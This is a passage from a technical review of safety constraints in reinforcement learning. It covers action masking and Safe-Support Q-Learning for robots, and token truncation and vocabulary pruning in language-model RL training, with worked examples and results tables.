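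Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each. None of the protected agents violated the safety limits, but the unprotected agents did during training, and some violations continued after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average of the three methods. With a penalty for unsafe proposals, it also earned more on average than the unprotected agents.

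Masking did less well on the quadrotor, but the version in that study required the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full action range. The 2024 study used more flexible masks. The table gives its average returns over ten seeds after training with PPO.

| Method | Navigation | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
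| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Truncation | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not tested |

Masking clearly beat replacement on navigation and Walker2D, but the methods performed about equally on the quadrotors. The allowed set covered an average of 70% of the action space in navigation, 28% and 25% for the quadrotors, and at most about 8% in Walker2D.

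The unprotected score on Walker2D is low because the episode ended as soon as the robot exceeded a limit on its total power. Truncation took about 170 times as long as ordinary PPO on this task, so the researchers left it out. The ray mask took 2.7 times as long as ordinary PPO, and the generator mask took 1.6 times as long.

### Safe-Support Q-Learning

The methods above correct or limit the policy being learned. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (April 2026), Lim, Jeong and Lee instead collect all the data with a separate behaviour policy meant to stay within a set of safe states. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to be random enough to try different safe actions. A designer can build it from hand-written rules or an existing controller, or fit it to recorded safe behaviour.

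The agent first learns action values. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimated value in the next state, which may belong to an unsafe action that the agent has never tried. Lim and colleagues instead average over the behaviour policy's actions, with extra weight on the better ones:

$$y = r + \gamma\tau\ln\sum_a \tilde{\pi}_b(a \mid s')\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s',a)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the learning target, $\tilde{\pi}_b$ is a slightly smoothed version of the behaviour policy, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the average favours high values. Once the values are trained, the method fixes them and derives the final policy in a separate step:

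$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\tilde{\pi}_b(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \tilde{\pi}_b(b \mid s)\exp(Q(s,b)/\tau)}$$

Suppose the behaviour policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, because the third is unsafe. Their estimated values are 1, 2 and 6, but the 6 is a neural network's error, and $\tau = 1$. Ordinary Q-learning would use 6 as the value of this state. The log-mean-exp average over the behaviour policy's actions, without smoothing, is 1.42, and the final policy's probabilities are 0.46, 0.54 and 0.

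Smoothing weakens this protection. Lim and colleagues mix a small uniform component into the behaviour policy so that every action has a positive probability in the formulas. If that component has a 1% weight, the unsafe action gets a probability of 0.33% in the smoothed policy $\tilde{\pi}_b$ but 25% in the final policy, because its value is overestimated. They point out that the smoothed policy never collects data, which keeps training safe but doesn't protect the final policy. Smoothing also seems unnecessary in the discrete case, since both formulas still work when an unsafe action has zero weight.

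The first test of Safe-Support Q-Learning used FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid with holes, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The behaviour policy gave zero probability to moves into holes. The method succeeded more often than the behaviour policy and learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning with the same behaviour policy.

The values of the untried unsafe moves stayed at zero for both methods. This is harmless here because a route to the goal has positive value. If each step gave a reward of −1 instead, an untried move with a value of zero would look better than any safe route, and ordinary Q-learning would choose it.

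The second test was CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, earning one point per step. An episode ends early if the pole tips past 12° or the cart leaves the track, and Lim and colleagues counted any angle beyond 9° as unsafe. They compared six versions of their method with up to six existing algorithms, using five seeds each. The versions with discrete actions reached optimal performance, while most of the other algorithms failed or were unstable. At the maximum return of 500, their method had the smallest average peak angle in every setting and the lowest share of episodes that passed 9° in almost every setting.

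The two versions that learned continuous actions from a fixed dataset did poorly. Lim and colleagues describe them as appearing safe but overly conservative. But an episode can score below 500 only if the pole tips past 12° or the cart leaves the track. The small pole angles suggest that the cart often left the track, and Lim and colleagues don't count that as an unsafe state.

### Gaussian noise and the loss of exact zero

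With continuous actions, Lim and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a controller's action or use a squashed Gaussian. In the first version, the force on the cart is

$$a = \text{clip}\big(\mu_b(s)+w,\ -1,\ 1\big), \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_b^2)$$

where $\mu_b(s)$ is the controller's choice. Clipping enforces only the simulator's own limits. Suppose the safe forces extend three standard deviations on either side of the controller's choice. The chance of at least one unsafe force in 500 steps is then about 74%. One such push may not tip the pole past 9°, because the controller can correct it, but the policy no longer gives unsafe actions exactly zero probability.

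This noise affects the real system during training, unlike the smoothing in the discrete version. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method allows a small probability of reaching unsafe states in practice.

The final policy is also Gaussian. Training chooses its mean $\mu$ by minimising an average of

$$\frac{(\mu+w-\mu_b)^2}{2\sigma_b^2} - \frac{Q(s,\mu+w)}{\tau}$$

where $w$ is now the final policy's own noise. The first term discourages the policy from moving away from the controller, but it doesn't set a limit. If the estimated value rises by $g$ per unit of force, the best mean is $g\sigma_b^2/\tau$ away from the controller's choice. With $g=2$, $\sigma_b=0.2$ and $\tau=0.1$, that is 0.8 units, or four standard deviations. An error in the learned values can therefore carry even the average action outside the safe range.

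A designer could restore exact zeros by truncating both policies to a verified safe set in each state, or by testing every action just before the agent takes it. Truncating only the behaviour policy would make the training loss infinite, because the final Gaussian would still give positive density to actions the behaviour policy excludes.

### What a safe set costs

If the safety rule allows every action taken by the best policy that uses only truly safe actions, the agent can still learn that policy, so the rule causes no lasting loss. The smaller action set can even speed up learning, as the masks did in the navigation task. If the rule excludes an action that this policy takes and no alternative is equally good, the agent's performance is permanently worse.

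Suppose the office also has a safe ramp beside the staircase, and each trip on the ramp earns 1.5. Always taking the ramp is worth 15, compared with 10 for the corridor. A rule that bans everything within two metres of the staircase also bans the ramp. The robot then gets 10 instead of 15, and it can't discover the mistake from corridor data, however much it collects. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever because its safety rule is so strict.

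When Stolz and colleagues removed the power limit in the Walker2D experiment, ordinary PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, but it almost always used actions that the limit would have forbidden. This suggests that the limit reduced reward only slightly there.

Restricting a policy to actions that appear in recorded data can't replace a safety rule, because harmful actions may be common in the data and safe ones may be missing from it.

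### Growing the safe set with evidence

A designer can start with a small safe set and let the agent extend it. This requires an assumption that lets the agent use what it measures in places it has visited to judge the safety of places it hasn't. Suppose a robot tips over on slopes steeper than 30°, and the slope changes by at most 5° per metre. If the robot measures a slope of 10°, every point within 4 metres is safe. If the sensor can be wrong by 2°, the distance falls to 3.6 metres. The robot can move to the edge of this area, measure again and extend it, as long as it can get back.

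Evidence collected away from the staircase can also improve the model behind the rule. If the designer cautiously assumes that the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the rule limits its speed to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the staircase. If tests in the corridor show that it can always brake at 2 metres per second squared or more, the limit rises to about 2.8 metres per second.

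But a hundred good stops on a dry floor don't prove that the next one will be as good. Krasowski and colleagues therefore use a separate group for methods with probabilistic guarantees, which may occasionally allow an unsafe action. This group includes many methods that expand their safe sets from experience. An exact guarantee still needs a worst-case limit that doesn't come from the robot's own successful trials.

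Some safe places may also remain out of reach. If the only way to the ramp passes a narrow ledge that the robot can't verify is safe, it will never add the ramp to its safe set by exploring. Someone would have to provide evidence from elsewhere, such as a survey of the building.

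## Restricting which tokens a language model may sample during reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek and Microsoft now give the least likely tokens zero probability during reinforcement learning, mainly to keep training stable. This seems to work if the training step uses the same set of allowed tokens as the sampling step. The effect on what a model can learn is much less clear, and the restriction doesn't stop the model from writing harmful text.

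### Cutting off the tail of the vocabulary

In reinforcement learning for a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which are always greater than zero.

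Small probabilities add up over a long answer. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, a 10,000-token answer contains about ten of them on average. Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common rules:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
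- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the most likely one.

The table applies them to two positions in a text, using a vocabulary of six tokens. At the first position, the model puts most of the probability on one token, with probabilities of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. At the second, the probability is spread more evenly, at 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05.

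| Rule | Confident position | Unsure position |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=3$ | Keeps 3, cuts 1% of probability | Keeps 3, cuts 25% |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Keeps 1, cuts 8% | Keeps 5, cuts 5% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | Keeps 2, cuts 3% | Keeps 6, cuts nothing |

Top-p and min-p keep more tokens when the model's probabilities are spread more evenly, just as sparsemax keeps more actions when their values are similar. Unlike sparsemax, all three rules preserve the relative probabilities that softmax gives the remaining tokens.

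### When sampling and training use different sets

Suppose the sampler keeps a set $S$ of tokens, which have a total probability of $Z$ under the model's full softmax policy $\pi$. It then draws from

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{Z} \ \text{ for } a \in S, \qquad \mu(a \mid s) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

If the training step still uses the full softmax, the training policy differs from the sampling policy even before the first update. PPO and its relative GRPO weight each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. That ratio should start at 1, but here it starts at $Z$. Some methods multiply the ratios over a whole response. With $Z = 0.97$ at each of 1,000 positions, the product is about $6\times10^{-14}$, so the response would have almost no effect on training.

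The full softmax also changes the logits of tokens that the sampler can't draw. Let $A_k$ be the advantage of token $k$ and $\bar{A}$ the average advantage of the tokens drawn at that position. For an excluded token, the average push on its logit would be

$$\underbrace{\pi_k\,(A_k-\bar{A})}_{\text{full sampling}} \qquad \text{but becomes} \qquad \underbrace{-\pi_k\,\bar{A}}_{\text{truncated sampling}}$$

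Suppose the model has just made a mistake in a calculation, so that every continuation has an advantage of −0.5. With full sampling, each draw of another token raises the logit of token $k$ slightly, and the rare draws of $k$ lower it enough that the average change is zero. If truncation excludes $k$, only the increases remain, so training makes $k$ more likely even though the model has never tried it there.

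The remedy is to store the sampler's mask of the tokens kept at each position and set all other logits to minus infinity during training. Sampling and training then both use $\pi/Z$, so the ratio starts at 1 again. The excluded logits get no gradient, as with the masks for invalid actions described earlier.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's open model, includes this masking step among its measures for stabilising training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) adopts it from DeepSeek for a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Training diverged within a few steps without the mask, and the policy moved much less when it was used. This is one company's observation about its own training system, which allowed the mismatch to grow large because it took five gradient steps between updates of the sampling model and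 used responses up to 40 gradient steps old.

Microsoft AI set $p$ to 0.97, so the sampler excluded at most 3% of the probability at each position. A larger $p$ improved exploration but made the masks harder to transfer. For a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, a mask with one bit per token takes about 25 kilobytes per position, or 3.2 gigabytes for a response of 128,000 tokens. A list of only the kept tokens would usually be much shorter but would grow with $p$.

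Microsoft AI's reward penalized non-English words in the model's reasoning. Top-p sampling was about as effective as this penalty at preventing single, unlikely foreign-language tokens.

Restricting the policy itself, and not only the sampler, is an older idea. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced NLPO, which keeps a second copy of the policy and updates it only at intervals. The current policy can sample only tokens in that copy's top-p set, so the mask can lag behind the policy. The newer method instead takes the mask from the policy that generated the response.

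### The case for the full vocabulary

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, turn truncation off because it can invalidate a lower bound they use on how much an update improves the expected reward. The bound subtracts a penalty for the distance between the sampling policy and the trained one, and training can measure that distance only from sampled tokens. This requires coverage, meaning that the sampler must be able to draw every token the trained policy might choose.

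For example, suppose the sampler gives two tokens probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, while the trained policy gives them 0.6 and 0.3 and gives a third token 0.1. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.1. An estimate from sampled tokens is only 0.05, because the sampler never produces the third token.

Reusing the mask restores coverage, since both policies then give the third token zero probability. But the guarantee applies to a policy restricted by the old mask, and the model's own top-p set may be different after the update.

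Training on the full vocabulary can also succeed, though it may need other protection against collapse. Yang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model and updated the copy used for sampling only every eight steps. Plain GRPO and its variant GSPO both collapsed after more than 400 steps. Their method limits updates more strictly for tokens whose probability differs most between sampling and training. Combined with GSPO and a technique that replays the model's internal routing, it raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 9.4% to 34.8%.

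### Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning

Token probabilities can differ between sampling and training even when neither step excludes any tokens. Most laboratories generate text with software built for speed and compute gradients with software built for precision. The two add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the same model produces slightly different logits in each.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, assume that no logit differs by more than $\epsilon$. If the training software gives a token probability $p$, the difference in its log-probability satisfies

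$$|\Delta| \le 2\epsilon\,(1-p)$$

Strictly, this bound holds only in the limit of small $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.02 for a token with probability one in a million. The errors also tend to have the same sign, because the sampler is more likely to draw a rare token when it has overestimated that token's probability. These overestimates therefore accumulate over a long response instead of cancelling.

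Their method, Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning, applies min-p with a fraction of $\rho = e^{-13}$, or about 0.0000023. It keeps a token if its logit is no more than 13 below the highest. This is far more permissive than top-p at 0.97, which can remove a token with a probability of 2%.

The training step uses the gradient of the restricted policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln\pi_S(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\ln\pi(a \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_{k\sim\pi_S}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

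Here $\pi_S$ is the policy after pruning. The second term subtracts the average over the remaining tokens, so the gradient no longer includes the logits of the 100,000 or more tokens in the tail.

Where DeepSeek and Microsoft AI store the sampler's mask, Li, Xu and colleagues have the sampling and training software each work out their own set of allowed tokens. This saves storage, but the two sets can differ on borderline tokens. If a sampled token falls outside the training software's set, its probability ratio is zero and the whole response drops out of the update.

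The mismatch bound doesn't explain why such a mild cut helps. For a token with probability 0.1, the limit in the example is 0.018, nearly as high as for the rarest tokens, yet pruning keeps such tokens. The paper's conclusion calls the tail a region of "unbounded divergence", but its own bound limits the difference to $2\epsilon$. The logits of very unlikely tokens may have larger errors than the rest, though the bound assumes a single $\epsilon$ for all tokens. Or rare tokens may do harm for another reason, such as causing mistakes later in the answer.

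### How much reward pruning can cost

Pruning changes the goal of training, because the model now maximises the expected reward of the pruned policy. Li, Xu and colleagues bound the difference from the original expected reward $J$:

$$|J_S - J| \le R_{\max}\,T\,(1-Z_{\min})$$

where $J_S$ is the expected reward after pruning, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, $T$ is the length of the response and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest share of probability that pruning retains at any position. With rewards of 0 or 1, the difference can't exceed 1 anyway. At their maximum length of 16,384 tokens, the bound is therefore informative only if the excluded probability stays below 1/16,384, or about 0.00006 per token.

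The exact distance between the two policies' responses is smaller. It equals the probability that a response from the full policy contains at least one excluded token, and this probability also limits the change in expected reward. The table compares the two limits when the excluded tokens have the same total probability at every position.

| Excluded probability per token | Published bound | Chance of at least one excluded token |
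|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 0.00001 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.00006 | 0.98 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 1.6 | 81% |

Li, Xu and colleagues state that the retained probability is effectively 1.0 in nearly all contexts. That is plausible, but the threshold doesn't guarantee it, because 100,000 tokens just below the cut-off could together hold up to 18% of the probability. Measuring the excluded probability during training would show which row of the table applies.

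For top-p at 0.97, the published bound becomes uninformative after 33 tokens if truncation removes the full 3% of probability at each position. Most long responses from the full policy would then include a token that the truncated policy can't produce. The truncated policy may still get as much reward or more, since removing bad tokens can raise the reward.

### Results on a 14-billion-parameter model

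Li, Xu and colleagues tested pruning on Qwen3-14B-Base with mathematics problems. Their basic algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other 15 responses to the same problem. They updated the model once per batch of new responses, so any mismatch between sampling and training came from the software, not from old data.

Without a correction, training collapsed early. Weighting tokens by the probability ratio, with a cap on large weights, left a persistent mismatch and lower scores. Pruning kept the mismatch stable throughout. Combining pruning with a method that masks tokens with extreme ratios gave the best result, scoring 26.55% higher on a 2025 mathematics competition than the uncorrected run had at its peak.

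The experiment supports pruning as a way to stabilise training, but the headline gain is for pruning combined with a ratio mask, measured against a run that collapsed. A comparison with the ratio mask alone would better show how much pruning itself contributes. The paper reports no repeated runs. Every method, including the uncorrected one, discarded a response if any token's ratio fell below 0.0001, so the collapse happened despite that safeguard.

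### How many tokens to allow

Stability doesn't determine how narrow the set of allowed tokens should be. In *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs. They chose difficult problems, which the model had solved at most twice in five attempts before this training. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

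They trained three versions of the model, which sampled from the full vocabulary, the 10 most likely tokens and the 20 most likely tokens. A fourth version started with 10, widened to 20 after 50 million generated tokens and allowed the full vocabulary after 100 million. They compared the versions at 150 million generated tokens, including those in failed answers, and evaluated them all with the same sampling settings. The table gives the estimated share of validation problems solved per attempt, over three runs of each version.

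| Tokens allowed in training | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Range of runs | Longest gap between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.3% | 2.5 | 16.0–21.0% | 106 million tokens |
| 10 | 21.5% | 2.6 | 18.5–23.2% | 117 million |
| 20 | 23.4% | 1.3 | 21.9–24.3% | 43 million |
| 10, then 20, then all | 23.3% | 2.5 | 20.5–25.3% | 102 million |

Every run that sampled from 20 tokens did better than every run that sampled from the full vocabulary, which is the clearest sign that a narrower set saves tokens. The widening schedule beat a fixed limit of 10 in all three matched pairs, by 1.8 points on average, but did no better than a fixed limit of 20.

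The researchers rarely evaluated the models at exactly 150 million tokens, so these figures are estimates, interpolated linearly between the nearest checkpoints. The last column shows how far apart those checkpoints could be. One run of the schedule had no evaluation between 51 and 154 million tokens, so both changes in support went almost entirely unobserved. The standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from interpolation.

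The gain from widening also weakened in follow-up tests. In a second set of three comparisons, one of which reused earlier runs, the schedule beat the fixed limit of 10 by only 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Going straight from 10 tokens to the full vocabulary at 100 million had the best average, but it beat the fixed limit in only two of three runs. In one set of runs tested on 300 separate problems, the schedule and the fixed limit of 10 both solved 23.87%, and full support solved 23.07%. The interval for the difference between the schedule and the fixed limit was −2.8 to 2.9 points.

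GRPO-style training learns only from groups of responses that include both right and wrong answers. Sampling from a wider set of tokens, which might make answers more varied, did not produce more of these groups per million tokens late in training. The schedule and the fixed limit of 10 each produced 8.1, while going straight to full support produced 7.5 because its answers were longer.

The study applied the mask only during sampling, and the trained policy kept its full softmax. Training weighted each token's update by the ratio of its full-softmax probability to its sampling probability, capped at 2. Apart from numerical differences, that ratio is $Z$. If the top 10 tokens hold 80% of the probability at some position, the update there shrinks by a fifth. A narrow limit therefore changes the size of the updates as well as the text the model learns from, and Li, Mishra and colleagues say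 they can't attribute the results to exploration alone.

### Losing answers without excluding a token

Excluding a token removes a chance to learn only if the model would otherwise have sampled it. Suppose that solving a problem requires a token with a probability of 0.5% at one position. Microsoft AI samples 128 responses per problem. If all 128 reach that position, a full policy has a 47% chance of sampling the token at least once. Top-p at 0.97 may reduce that chance to zero. For a token at the threshold of Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning, the full policy's chance across the same 128 responses is at most about one in 3,500, so pruning the token very rarely removes a chance to learn.

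Models can also stop producing some correct answers in practice, even though softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Invisible Leash?* by giving models from before and after reinforcement learning the same questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. They count a question as within a model's "empirical support" if at least one attempt is correct. This measures effective rather than formal support, because a correct answer with nonzero probability may never be sampled. For example, a question with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt has a 64% chance of being counted after 1,024 attempts.

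Training made many answers much easier to obtain. ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 96% of hard graph-colouring problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions on the first attempt and the original model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved only 30% and the original model solved 40%.

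For all eight trained models in the main comparison, training removed more questions from the set the model could solve than it added. The second version of ProRL could still solve 2,388 of the questions that the original model could solve, but it lost 175 others and gained 48 new ones. The changes were small for models with 14 billion parameters, one of which lost 23 questions and gained 8. On three kinds of puzzle, however, the first version of ProRL kept its lead over the original model at every number of attempts tested.

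Luck alone is unlikely to produce this imbalance. A question that both models solve once in 1,000 attempts will often count for only one of them, but it is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Guessing is a more serious problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues note that a benchmark may check only the final answer, not the reasoning. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, the original model scored 93.3% on the 2024 competition and ProRL scored 83.3%, but the original model's score may include answers it could not derive.

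The losses also depend on the training method. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the reinforcement-trained model solved 41% on one attempt, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, it solved 55%, compared with 67% for the fine-tuned model and 63% for the original. In another experiment, the share of olympiad problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

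The study shows that giving every token nonzero probability isn't enough to ensure that the model can still find rare solutions in practice. It doesn't show whether truncated sampling reduces or worsens the losses, because it compares complete training recipes.

### Corrections from outside the policy

A model can also learn from good tokens that it would almost never draw if another model supplies them. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MINTRL*, insert short corrections into responses that the trained model otherwise writes itself. For mathematics, the procedure is:

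1. The trained model writes up to 512 tokens.
2. A second model looks for the first wrong step.
3. If it finds one, it deletes everything from that step onwards and writes up to 64 tokens in its place.
4. The trained model continues from there, with at most four reviews per response.

The reward still depends only on the final answer. The training loss compares the change in a response's log-probability to how much better than average the response was, so it can be computed without the probability with which the second model generated each token.

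This loss requires the trained model to give every inserted token a positive probability. If a top-p mask excluded one, its log-probability would be minus infinity, as happens when a sparse policy learns from recorded actions. To combine the two methods, the mask would have to allow the inserted tokens. In one version of their method, Chen and colleagues replace the old policy's log-probability for inserted tokens with a constant, because very low values would otherwise keep the model too close to its old behaviour.

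They also derive a limit on how unlikely a corrected response can be under the model's own policy. If the model gives the best next token a probability of at least $\nu$ at every position, and corrections replace $N$ tokens, the corrected response can be up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times less likely than the rarest response the model could find without corrections. With $\nu = 0.01$ and two replaced tokens, the factor is 10,000. But $N$ counts tokens, so four corrections of 64 tokens each give $N = 256$. Even with $\nu = 0.5$, the factor is then about $10^{77}$, so the formula can't guarantee that the model will be able to learn from such a response.

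The table gives average scores on three mathematics and three programming benchmarks. The strongest rival is the best of the other methods tested, which also learned from a second model.

| Model and subject | GRPO | Strongest rival | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, mathematics | 17.7 | 26.0 | 35.5 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, programming | 47.0 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 52.7 | 55.4 | 55.7 |
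| 4 billion parameters, programming | 65.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 |

The large gain was for the small model in mathematics, where the second model was much stronger than the one being trained. For the larger model, the lead over the best rival was under one point. All the scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, so they are somewhat inflated.

Performance was best when the second model had written about 2–4% of the tokens. With too many corrections, the trained model did worse than with none. The method also beat GRPO when the second model was just the original version of the trained model, given extra information about the problem, so the second model doesn't have to be a stronger one.

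Chen and colleagues measured coverage only up to 32 attempts, where their method still had higher coverage than GRPO. ProRL's disadvantage on the leg-counting task appeared at much higher numbers of attempts, so it remains open whether outside corrections prevent that kind of loss.

### Unlikely tokens and harmful text

Li, Xu and colleagues call the tokens that survive pruning a "safe" vocabulary, meaning safe from numerical error. The studies of truncation measure whether training stays stable and how much a model learns per generated token, not whether its answers are harmful. A dangerous answer can consist entirely of likely tokens. No list of permitted tokens can serve the same purpose as safety rules for robots, because the harm usually lies in the answer as a whole.

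Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reward that treats both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects, weighted by the severity of the possible harm. Truncation can interfere with such a reward. Suppose the first token of a model's answer to a dangerous request determines whether it complies or refuses, and the model samples the complying token 98% of the time and the refusing token 2% of the time. Top-p sampling at 0.97 keeps only the complying token, so the model never refuses during training and there is no refusal for the reward to reinforce.

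If the model instead refuses 98% of the time, truncation keeps the dangerous answers from appearing in training. The mask leaves only one token at the first position, so the gradient there is zero and training does not directly make compliance less likely. If a company later ran the model without truncation, the model could give a dangerous answer to about one such request in 50.
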